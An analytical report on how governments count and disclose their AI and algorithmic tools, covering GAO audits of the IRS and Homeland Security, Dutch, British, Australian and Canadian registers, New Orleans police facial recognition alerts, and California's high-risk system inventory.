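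The IRS had reported only 10 uses in August 2022. Much of the growth since then came from new uses, as 84 of the 126 began between June 2022 and June 2025. But GAO also found 43 uses that the IRS had begun before August 2022 but did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, and did not list it until June 2025.

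Changes in the rules also affected the total. Under federal guidance, agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024, so an agency could report fewer uses in 2024 without giving up any tools.

#### What counts as one use

GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries in the June 2025 inventory. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development.

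GAO and the IRS disagreed about whether some entries combined several uses. The IRS developed one model to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later used it to choose returns that looked risky, and the IRS kept all three uses in one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because each use could have its own start date and risks, and one might count as high-impact AI while another did not.

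This resembles the argument over whether New York's police could use a camera policy to cover a walking robot. GAO has the better case because the later applications affect different groups of taxpayers, and the model's risks and benefits may differ between them. But the IRS could cite its own definition of a use case, which allows several models to serve one business need.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to how many people the tools affect. The IRS listed 13 voice bots and chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions, and the public had nearly 25 million sessions with them in the 2025 filing season. Each bot counts as one entry, as does a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their benefits.

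The IRS began reviewing each entry in its AI inventory in 2024, but its AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, in early 2025 and suspended the reviews. The team then accepted entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit because it considered a partial entry better than none. This probably kept more tools on the list but gave readers less information about them.

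#### Tools on neither list

GAO's auditors looked for missing tools by reading documents and interviewing the officials who would have been responsible for them. They found two groups of these tools, both involving contractors.

One omission from the IRS's AI inventory was the AI that ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometrics. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. After GAO reported the omission in June 2025, the IRS started adding two entries for the company's tools.

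The other group belonged to the Criminal Investigation unit, which uses several AI tools to gather online information to build criminal cases. Its officials said OMB's 2024 instructions had been unclear about commercial products, and that they might have left tools out because an entry would have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed list for sensitive tools. The unit planned to add seven uses.

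GAO did not estimate how many other tools were missing. About 80% of the uses in the June 2025 inventory involved some contracting, but procurement officials had not reviewed the agency's existing contracts for AI and had no plans to as of May 2025. They warned that a keyword search could miss tools because contracts often describe the result the agency wants, not the technology that will produce it. But an official who had piloted such searches thought they were feasible. The IRS had also bought software that uses AI to search the full text of contracts, and had listed it in its inventory.

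The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations. Its February 2026 policy explains more clearly how the rules apply to contractors' AI and to sensitive uses.

### Four findings on Homeland Security

Official reviewers have reached four different findings about the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory since 2023. The findings are compatible because the reviewers looked at different things.

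In December 2023 the department was one of the 15 agencies with incomplete or inaccurate entries. Two months later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the two cybersecurity uses in the department's inventory. Officials admitted that one of them was not AI and that the department did not check whether the uses it listed were AI. In October 2024 the department issued guidance that made a manager in each component responsible for accuracy and a department-wide official responsible for reviewing submissions. GAO closed its recommendation based on that guidance, which set out a procedure but was not evidence of how well staff would follow it.

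GAO also looked beyond the inventory at how the department managed the one genuine cybersecurity tool, which detects personal information so that the department does not share it unnecessarily. GAO found that the department had fully adopted four of 11 recommended practices, partly adopted five and not adopted two. The department had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether the data was reliable, and an accurate inventory entry would not have ruled out either failing.

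The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) own inspector general compared the department's internal AI inventory with its public reporting. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that 66 uses on the internal inventory had been left out of public reporting without a formal justification. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), which dates the inspector general's report to February 2025, reports that the omitted uses included a facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

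The department's next inventory, published in January 2026, listed 238 uses, including 86 in law enforcement. ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year, to 51. In February, according to EconoTimes, GAO found that this inventory contained the required information. GAO did not establish whether the systems gave accurate results or what effects they had. The finding probably follows up on the 2023 recommendation that the department supply the required information and make its entries fit the instructions.

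The entry for Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets ICE officers check faces and fingerprints, shows how little such a finding can guarantee. When asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The department answered the question but gave no results from the monitoring and no error rate for the app. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

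A check of required fields also cannot detect omitted uses, which was the problem the inspector general found. If the department had again left 66 uses off the public list, the remaining entries could still have been complete.

### The Dutch 5%

For its October 2024 report, *Focus on AI in Central Government*, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked agencies which AI systems they had. Seventy public bodies reported 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the national algorithm register. The bodies had no record of having weighed the risks of more than half the systems.

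The 5% is a useful measure of how much a citizen could learn from the register, but not of compliance, because registration was still voluntary when the Court did its survey. An agency that left a system out may have ignored a request from ministers without breaking a law.

Even if registration had been a legal duty, the 433 systems would be the right denominator only if all of them had to be registered. If a law had applied to only 60 of them, including all 22 registered systems, the registered share would have been 37%. If it had applied to 200, again including those 22, the share would have been 11%. The Court's figure also does not describe the whole register, because the survey counted AI systems, while the register is for algorithms more generally, including simple rule-based ones.

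The finding on risk is similarly limited, because an agency may have discussed a system's dangers without writing anything down, and an auditor cannot verify an unrecorded discussion. The missing record is itself a failure, since a public body may later have to explain a decision to the person it affected.

The Court also warned that agencies have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The European Union's AI Act places much heavier duties on high-risk systems, and the agency that would have to carry them out is usually the first to judge the risk. The survey did not establish how many systems agencies had misclassified.

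American agencies face the same temptation. EconoTimes reports that Homeland Security decided that ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from records for immigration enforcement, was not high-impact AI, although OMB presumes that tools in its category are. The department says officers review the leads before acting on them, which may justify the decision. But the decision also exempted the department from the safeguards required for high-impact AI, and readers of the inventory can judge it only by the department's explanation.

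### Britain and Australia

British scrutiny has produced a count of published records but no matching count of the tools they should cover. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee noted in its March 2025 report, *Use of AI in Government*, that public bodies had published only 33 algorithmic transparency records by January 2025, eleven months after ministers made the records mandatory for departments.

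The closest figure to a count of required records comes from the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament. In its survey published in March 2024, 32 of the 87 public bodies that responded (37%) said they had deployed AI. Comparing the 33 records with these 32 bodies would not measure compliance, because one body can have many tools, some AI tools are out of scope, and some tools that need a record do not use AI. The committee's complaint about slow progress is reasonable, but neither figure shows what share of the required records was missing.

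The Australian Information Commissioner's January 2026 review examined whether 23 agencies disclosed their use of automated decision-making. This is a more specific test than Australia's AI policy sets, since the policy requires most agencies only to publish a general statement about AI. But the review counted agencies, as GAO did in 2023, so it cannot show what share of tools were disclosed.

### How each design would handle the same missing tool

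The ID.me case is a good test of these methods because the tool was in use, taxpayers dealt with it directly, and it was missing from both the IRS's internal and public inventories.

| Design | Example | Would it have found ID.me's AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the required fields | GAO on 20 agencies, 2023 | No, because there was no entry to check |
| Compare public and internal lists | Inspector general on Homeland Security | No, because the tool was on neither list |
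| Survey agencies | Netherlands Court of Audit | Probably not, because officials did not know that the company used AI |
| Search contracts and question officials | GAO on the IRS | Yes |

A survey can still find tools that a comparison of lists would miss. The SBA's fraud tool was on no list in 2021, but someone in the loan programmes presumably knew about it and could have reported it if asked. The results depend on who receives the questionnaire. If the SBA had received the Dutch survey in 2022 and its chief information officer had filled it in without asking other offices, the agency would have reported no tools.

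Comparing the internal list with the published one works best when an agency knows about a tool and has decided not to publish it. Of the four designs, only this one can readily distinguish withholding from ignorance, because somebody must have reported a tool for it to be on the internal list. The auditor must then check whether the agency had a lawful reason to withhold the tool.

Audits are the most thorough way to check AI inventories, but also the slowest. GAO worked from April 2024 to March 2026 on its audit of the IRS, whose inventory contained 126 AI uses. That audit also covered staffing and investment, and it gave examples of tools missing from the inventory but no total. Across the federal government, agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, 70% more than for 2024, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

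## Independent counts of what agencies have published

Researchers outside government can check a whole government's published documents within a few months, though they cannot question officials or read contract files, as GAO did at the tax service. They list the agencies or tools that a rule covers, search for the document required for each one, and score what they find.

These counts depend on the choice of denominator, as the audits do. They also depend on the quality of the search, because published documents that a poor search overlooks are counted as missing.

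### How Australia's compliance rate ranged from 45% to 100%

Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement describing their use of AI across the agency. Several groups have counted these statements. The most detailed count is in *AI Transparency in Practice*, by University of Sydney researchers Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026). When they began in August 2025, they could find no public list of the statements or of the agencies required to publish one. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and freedom of information, gave them a list with 224 entries, and they matched 198 of these to a website.

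The researchers first wrote code to run Google searches across government websites, much as a technically able member of the public might. The code extracted the text of 29 statements. When they changed it to collect links instead of text, it returned 110 results. They then searched each agency's own website, first with a program and then by hand, and found 101 statements.

Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* (2025), an early summary of the results, reported that only 29 agencies had "easily identifiable" statements. This probably exaggerates how hard the statements were to find. In the full report, the researchers attribute the low number mainly to their scraping technique and the format of the pages. Some statements may have been PDFs, for example, or may have loaded only when a reader scrolled down, and a person could have opened many of these without trouble. Better evidence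 that statements were hard to find is that very few agencies linked to them from a main menu, although the official standard recommends doing so.

The early summary gave a compliance rate of about 45% (101 out of 224). The researchers warned that the list included defence and intelligence bodies, as well as corporate bodies (public bodies legally separate from the government). Statements are only recommended for all of these. In November 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy, sent the researchers its own list of 92 bodies. The researchers understood that the DTA considered all 92 compliant.

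Two other groups used different lists. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 173 bodies in November 2025 and also found 101 statements. Swift (2025) at the Australian National University set up a program for *APS AI Tracker* that saves a copy of every statement each day. In June 2026, the tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* listed 126 agencies, of which 112 had published a statement, three had not, and 11 were exempt.

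| Count | Statements | Bodies on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney researchers, full list | 101 | 224 | 45% |
| Sydney researchers, bodies with a website | 101 | 198 | 51% |
| Pan and colleagues | 101 | 173 | 58% |
| APS AI Tracker, all agencies | 112 | 126 | 89% |
| APS AI Tracker, without exempt agencies | 112 | 115 | 97% |
| Digital Transformation Agency | 92 | 92 | 100% |

The number of statements varies far less than the number of bodies, so most of the disagreement is about which bodies the policy covers.

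Neither 45% nor 100% is a good estimate. The commissioner's list included entries that could not have published their own statement, such as the Attorney-General as an individual office-holder. The DTA's list consisted of bodies that had published statements, so a count based on it was almost certain to give 100%. It even included a health agency that closed in 2014, and the researchers could find no website or statement for it. Pan and colleagues' list was meant to contain only bodies that had to publish, but it is almost twice as long as the DTA's and probably includes many corporate bodies.

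After removing the clear exemptions, Weatherall and colleagues could find no statement for 30 bodies that might have been required to publish one, including the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency. The DTA considers the 30 out of scope, according to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The DTA is probably right about many of them, since several are corporate bodies.

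The DTA has since changed its view of which agencies must publish. In March 2026, its new central list, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, included the Net Zero Economy Authority among the mandatory publishers. This is almost certainly the "Net Zero Economy Agency" among the researchers' 30. The list also included the Australian Skills Quality Authority, which had published a statement but was not on the DTA's November list.

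If all 30 bodies had been required to publish statements, adding them to the DTA's 92 would have put compliance at 75%. This is a rough lower estimate for late 2025 and is more realistic than 45%.

### What the Australian statements contain

One member of the Sydney team read all 110 statements in the final dataset, which included some from bodies that had published voluntarily. Fourteen bodies said they did not use AI, and the team member could not tell whether another five did. The online safety regulator, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various corporate functions, which could describe either current practice or a plan.

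Other statements left out required information. Fourteen did not address human oversight, including seven from bodies that were using AI. Eleven did not say that the body had appointed an official accountable for AI, including eight from bodies using AI.

A further 19 statements complied but were uninformative. Under the standard, agencies report uses where the public may "directly interact with, or be significantly impacted by, AI" without human review. The Treasury, for example, replied in nearly the same words that it had no such uses. This could mean that the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, that the AI affects people only slightly, or that it affects them significantly but a human reviews its output. Weatherall and colleagues blamed the standard for combining three questions in one and recommended separating them.

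The trade mark office, IP Australia, did better under the same standard, explaining that it had a fully automated trade mark checking tool that the public could use directly. The standard does not require examples like this, but they were the most useful information in the statements.

Pan and colleagues sorted every sentence in their 101 statements by topic and found that more than 92% of the statements mentioned monitoring. The Sydney researchers wrote that very few statements set out monitoring or evaluation processes. Both findings can be right, because a statement can promise to monitor AI without describing a process for doing so. Only about 41% of the statements defined AI, although whether an agency says it uses AI depends on the definition.

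The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but not easy to read. By a standard readability formula, the median statement usually requires some college education, about the same as the privacy policies of popular mobile apps. Pan and colleagues also had the AI model GPT-5 grade the statements on four aspects of plain language, and the average score was 1.55 out of 4. The test was strict, as it counted words like "assess" and "prepare" as bureaucratic. Fifty other Australian government documents averaged 1.84 on the same test, so most of the problem is not specific to AI.

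The statements also share much of their wording. The DTA's own statement serves as a model, and Swift found that many agencies had adopted nearly all of it. In June 2026 the tracker rated the health department's statement 0% original, meaning that all of its text also appeared in other statements or in the template. Copied text can still be accurate, especially when two agencies use the same office software, but it is little evidence that anyone investigated what the agency was using.

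Daily copies of agencies' statements have revealed faults in some that had already passed a basic check. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency* found all eight elements it checks for in that agency's statement. But in October 2026 the statement gave February 2025 as the date of its last update, although the agency had promised to review it at least once a year. That same month, the Information Commissioner's office, which had previously said it did not use AI, rewrote its statement to disclose several uses. The new version had the placeholder "XXXXX" instead of the date of the update, according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*.

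Some statements have improved. In 2025 the federal police wrote only that they were exploring ways to "enrich data", which could have meant anything from cleaning up audio to predicting who would offend. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* records that by October 2026 the police listed uses including transcription, translation and object recognition. They still withheld detailed examples to protect sensitive capabilities.

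The Information Commissioner's review of automated decision-making, published in January 2026, shows that the public can learn little even when the publication rate is high. The office searched for public evidence, including in AI transparency statements, that 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions were doing so. It found none for 74% of them, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. This figure is not a rate of concealment, because some of those agencies may never have used their authority, but a member of the public could not have told which ones had.

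### American plans: high rates at large agencies

Researchers at Stanford University have counted how many American agencies published the AI plans that presidential orders required. These plans describe how an agency intends to manage AI but do not list its tools, so they can't be used to judge how complete the AI inventories are.

Researchers found in 2022 that only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans due under a 2019 order on AI leadership. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, examined later requirements from a 2024 White House memorandum, since rescinded. It told agencies to appoint a chief AI officer by May and publish a compliance plan by late September. Agencies that did not use AI could publish a declaration saying so instead.

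The researchers used information that was public on 20 October 2024. They searched for the chief AI officers of 266 agencies and reported separate results for 35 major ones. These were the 24 large departments and agencies covered by a federal law on financial management, and 11 other independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees.

| What the agency made public | All 266 agencies | 35 major agencies |
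|---|---|---|
| Name of its chief AI officer | 80 (30%) | 33 (94%) |
| Compliance plan or declaration of no AI use | 55 (21%) | 30 (86%) |

Of the 35 major agencies, 22 (63%) published by the deadline. They included 19 of the 24 large departments and agencies, but only 3 of the 11 independent ones.

Compliance probably improved greatly, as Wang and colleagues concluded, but the two figures they compared, 12% and 86%, concern different documents and different groups of agencies. The 86% covers only major agencies, which have more staff and receive more attention from the White House. Across all 266 agencies, the share was 21%. That figure may understate compliance, because an agency could have appointed an officer or written a plan without posting the information where the researchers could find it.

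Of the 55 agencies, 42 had published a plan. The researchers checked what these plans covered.

| Item in the plan | Agencies | Share of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| An internal body to govern AI | 37 | 88% |
| Barriers to responsible use of AI | 28 | 67% |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 25 | 60% |
| Safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 | 33% |
| How the agency applies those safeguards | 9 | 21% |

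Most agencies cited a committee, but only about a fifth explained how their safeguards for generative AI worked. Agencies that left out the explanation may still have had safeguards, since an outside reader can score only what an agency chose to write down.

### Canada's assessments and the longer lists

Canada's departments publish a separate algorithmic impact assessment for each system, so the number of assessments shows little about compliance without an independent list of systems. Early press reports found only one published assessment, and by spring 2024 there were fewer than 20. At that time, a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government. The government opened its own AI register in November 2025 with more than 400 systems.

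Dividing the number of assessments by either total would greatly understate compliance. A translation tool for staff or a research model does not need an assessment, because it does not help decide a client's case. Tools covered by the directive's exemptions for the Canada Revenue Agency, national security and older systems do not need one either. To measure compliance, someone would have to check each tool on the longer lists against these exclusions. That requires knowing how officials use the tool's output, which a short register entry may not explain.

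The assessments can be fairly informative. In one, the immigration department rates its system for sorting visitor visa applications at level II, or moderate impact. The department says the system can find routine applicants eligible but never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. The assessment includes the department's answers to the questionnaire, so readers can see how it arrived at its rating, though not whether the answers are true.

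### Britain's growing register

Public bodies had published only seven algorithmic transparency records before Britain made them mandatory for departments in February 2024. None came from the Home Office or the Department for Work and Pensions, according to *Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make Government AI transparent* by the Public Law Project, a legal charity that studies automated decisions.

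The mandate had little immediate effect. In late 2024, The Guardian found that many departments had still not listed their AI tools. Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government* quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, admitting that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms.

Publication then sped up. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had put the total at 33 records in January 2025. By early May it was 59, including 53 added in the previous 12 months, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) by the Government Digital Service, which runs the register. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 by April 2026. The highest count, 136 records from 73 public bodies, comes from *The closest thing to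 a public register of government AI*, an undated collection by Tesseract, an independent research project.

The register had passed 70 records by the summer of 2025, but that November a minister told Parliament there were "over 36", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). He may have used an old figure, since in May the Government Digital Service had announced 26 recent records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies, 36 in total.

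#### Had departments published every tool by the end of 2025?

The government says departments met a more demanding target. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 they had published records for all in-scope tools "currently identified" as of March 2025, and that this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

The first statement may well be true, but it would be true even if departments had missed many tools. The Government Digital Service had asked each organisation to find its own in-scope tools and publish a record for each. A tool that a department overlooked or wrongly judged out of scope was not on the list, so it did not count as missing.

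The claim also leaves out tools that departments identified after March 2025, and all tools at arm's-length bodies such as the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England. The government did not say how many tools departments had identified, so outsiders cannot compare that number with the number of records.

The second statement, about a full picture, does not follow from the first. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that no single mandatory reporting system "centrally tallies every operational tool", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The question was about all AI in live use, which is a different category from tools that need a record. But without a central list of tools, the government has no obvious way to check what departments left out.

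#### Comparing the register with an independent one

An independent list of tools can provide that check. Universities and civil society groups already run registers of public algorithms, and the Global Partnership on AI's survey *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) includes several of them. In Britain, the Public Law Project launched its Tracking Automated Government register in February 2023 with 41 tools. According to the Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), it had 55 by that October, when the official register had only a handful.

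By May 2025 the official register had 59 records, and the charity's register still had 55 tools. The charity looks for tools that influence decisions about matters such as policing, benefits and immigration, while the official register also includes chatbots and calculators. The similar totals therefore don't mean that the government had disclosed the tools the charity had found. The charity's total also depends on how much time its researchers have, so its lack of growth since 2023 does not show that the government stopped adopting tools.

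Matching the two registers tool by tool is more useful. In Open Forum, the Sydney researchers wrote in 2025 that many high-risk British systems identified by civil society groups were still missing from the official register. They did not say how many were missing or how many of the systems needed a record, since police forces and local councils, for example, do not have to publish. The article also predates the end-of-2025 deadline, so it casts doubt on the government's claim but does not disprove it.

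#### What counts as a British record

The official register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, gives every record equal prominence. One record describes a mortgage repayment calculator, and another describes a tool that assesses fraud risk in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Each counts as one record, although an error in the second tool could leave someone without money for food.

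Counting records also does not give the number of tools in use. The prison and probation service has a single record for more than one of its "risk of reoffending assessment tools". Another record is for a system that the organisation is still "proposing", which would check job advertisements.

Each record has a short summary and a longer technical section on the data, the risks and how the organisation obtained the tool, according to Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*. The summaries vary in how much they say about the consequences for people. The summary for a tax tool says that the tool predicts how businesses are likely to engage with debt recovery, but not what happens to a business with a poor prediction. By contrast, the summary for an online probation check-in service states that Amazon's facial comparison software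 matches a video from the person on probation with a photo on file.

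## Tools that came to light outside the disclosure process

An independent list can reveal a gap in an official one only if someone outside the agency knows about the missing tool. People often learn about such tools from court files, leaked documents or records requests. Reporters used this kind of evidence to check agencies' disclosures in New Orleans, in California's state government and at the US Department of Homeland Security.

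### Live facial recognition in New Orleans

The New Orleans City Council banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then lifted the ban in July 2022 during a rise in homicides. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the police had used the technology for years while it was not allowed.

In August 2022 the council passed an ordinance with safeguards on facial recognition. Every quarter, the police had to report to the chair of the council's criminal justice committee how often they requested searches, with information about the suspect and whether they made an arrest, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). An earlier draft also required a judge to approve each search, but the council dropped this requirement after judges said they needed to understand the technology better.

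The ordinance allowed searches for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not general surveillance of people in public. Officers had to send a still image to a state-run centre, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Police records given to the council showed that, since October 2022, this procedure had helped in only one case that led to an arrest.

The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, ran the network, which had more than 200 cameras with facial recognition. When a camera matched a passer-by to someone on the group's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Post dates the facial recognition cameras to early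 2023, while NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) dates them to 2022.

#### How many arrests?

In Facebook posts, Project NOLA has credited its facial recognition cameras with a role in at least 34 arrests. The Post could not verify that number because the city does not track such arrests and the group does not publish a full list. The true number could be higher, because Lagarde said he posted only a small fraction of his successful matches, or lower, because a police sergeant said Lagarde sometimes overstated his technology's role.

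At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, although the ordinance limited facial recognition to violent crimes. The police included none of the Project NOLA cases in their reports to the council. In most of the arrests for which the Post obtained detailed records, officers had not mentioned facial recognition in the police report either, so a defence lawyer reading it would not have known there was a match to challenge.

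#### How the police explained it

A police spokesman told The Post that the department "does not own, rely on, manage, or condone" officers' use of AI linked to the network. The district attorney compared Lagarde's information to a call from a resident who sees a crime through a window.

The comparison fits an unsolicited tip, but officers also asked Project NOLA for help. In 2024 a detective investigating a phone theft sent Lagarde still images of the thief. Lagarde used facial recognition to find a possible name. After police obtained an arrest warrant, he added the man to the watch list, and a few days later the camera system detected him and alerted officers. In the report, the detective credited Lagarde with helping to identify the suspect but did not mention facial recognition. The police said the detective had asked only for video, not for the man's location.

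The design of the reporting rule made the omission easier. According to The Lens, the quarterly reports covered requests to the state centre, which was the method the council allowed. The live alerts, which the council had prohibited, involved no such request, so the police could have reported every request accurately and still left out the alerts.

#### What happened afterwards

The Post began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025. On 8 April the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn them off until she was sure they were lawful. She said a captain had identified the problem during a review, though the Post's requests may have influenced the pause. The Post published its investigation in May.

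The closest thing to an official finding is Kirkpatrick's own conclusion that the alerts likely violated the ordinance, reported in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. She also began a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches were wrong. NPR's account that December includes no results from the review.

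After the pause began, Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. In December 2025, Lagarde said the group was still sending the police "unsolicited" tips. State police and federal agencies also continued to receive alerts.

Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that officers regained remote access to the cameras after a meeting on 4 November, but live facial recognition alerts remained suspended. Project NOLA had cut off the officers' access in September because the police had given homicide footage to a television company. The council had meanwhile postponed a vote on an ordinance that would have allowed live facial recognition under new reporting rules.

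The Post reported in 2024 that police in Austin and San Francisco had also used facial recognition indirectly, getting around local bans by asking officers in neighbouring towns to run searches. A list of the tools a department owns would not cover these searches or Project NOLA's alerts.

### California's nil return

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to compile an annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems at state agencies. For the first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of the 204 agencies surveyed responded, and none reported a high-risk system.

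CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers the state government, pointed to two well-known systems that seemed to qualify for disclosure. The corrections department used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores prisoners. The employment department had used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud. Over Christmas 2020, the department paused benefits for 1.1 million people, and about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate.

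The employment department refused to say whether it still used the software, because the information might help criminals. The technology department's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, said it was up to agencies to interpret the law and that he knew only what they reported.

#### What the definition covers

An automated decision system under the law must meet several conditions:

- it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI;
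- it produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation;
- the output assists or replaces a discretionary human decision;
- it materially affects people.

The system is high-risk if the decision has "a legal or similarly significant effect". The law's examples are decisions that affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

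These conditions leave room for judgment, but the law explicitly includes scores and covers systems that only assist an official, so the nil return rested on a strained reading at best. An agency might, for example, treat a score as background information that does not assist a decision. The technology department did not publish the agencies' reasons.

Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the risks of state agencies' algorithms under a proposed bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One person familiar with the estimates told CalMatters that they could not be true if agencies' reports that they had nothing to disclose were also true. Porat suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems. That could explain the discrepancy, but not why COMPAS was omitted, since the corrections department had used it for at least a decade.

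#### Six systems a year later

The same definition produced a different result in June 2026, when the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use.

| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Assesses prisoners' needs and recommends rehabilitation programmes |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts whether a person will be arrested for a felony within three years of release |
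| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams |
| Turnitin AI detector | California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment | Rates unemployment claims by fraud risk |

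The static risk assessment is an especially clear example of a high-risk system. People with its top score of 5 receive the "High Control" level of parole supervision and cannot join the state's community reentry programmes. The corrections department cannot change an automated score. Someone who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

The technology department attributed the longer list to more thorough evaluation, including meetings with agencies, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). That explanation is plausible, but the report describes interviews only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. After reassessing, six agencies withdrew seven systems. The process was therefore better at removing wrongly listed systems than at finding omitted ones, although agencies could submit late additions.

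Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. For example, the transport department's two tools inform general research, and the California Science Center had disabled the AI features of its cameras. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge. The department considered the system a mere compilation of data, but the name suggests it may do more.

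The law's scope is also still unclear. The California Department of Technology wrote that the six listed areas do not cover tax systems. But it accepted the employment department's fraud system under a separate category, "unemployment insurance", and the law introduces the six areas with the word "including", so the list may not be exhaustive. In that case, a tax system with a significant effect on people could qualify too.

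Other omissions are lawful because the law excludes the courts, the Legislature and the University of California. For example, courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts court orders (CalMatters, 2026), and they do not have to disclose it.

The technology department has a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, which the governor ordered in late 2023. The department refused to give CalMatters a copy, and its security chief said releasing the inventory would be an unnecessary security risk.

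### Mobile Fortify and ELITE

Unlike California's first return, Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory included the tools critics were worried about. FedScoop reported that Mobile Fortify, the face and fingerprint app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses, was a new entry. But ICE had been using it since 20 May 2025, more than eight months earlier.

Because inventories are annual, the rules allow a delay like this for a tool launched soon after the last inventory, unless the agency should already have listed it as in development. Officers could also use the app for more than ten months before April 2026, the deadline for agencies to apply the safeguards known as minimum practices to high-impact AI.

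ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) is a tool from the software company Palantir. The news site 404 Media obtained ELITE's user guide, and Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* compares the guide with the inventory entry. In *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, Anderson (2026) reported on a Homeland Security document with plans to give the Mobile Fortify technology to local police.

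| Tool | Inventory entry | What the reporting added |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | ICE sends faces, fingerprints and photos of identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection | Homeland Security plans to give the technology to local police, and some already have access |
| ELITE | Generative AI extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help officers build leads | Officers see a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a confidence score for the address |

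ELITE also draws on data from other parts of the government, including the Department of Health and Human Services, and lets agents choose which neighbourhoods to raid based on the density of targets. The inventory's description of address extraction may be accurate, but few readers would guess from it that agents can use the tool this way.

Local police use of Mobile Fortify could go undisclosed under both federal and city rules. The federal inventory covers federal agencies, so it doesn't have to show which local forces have the app. A city's surveillance ordinance may require its police to disclose the app, but many cities have no such ordinance. Even in cities that have one, a department that received the app without buying it might never start the approval process.

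### Complete entries that tell readers little

An agency can fill in every required field and still give the public little basis for judging a tool. Mobile Fortify's entry omits an error rate and states that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the app's matching models, according to EconoTimes. Customs and Border Protection runs the models, so ICE disclaims responsibility for testing the accuracy of the matches its officers act on.

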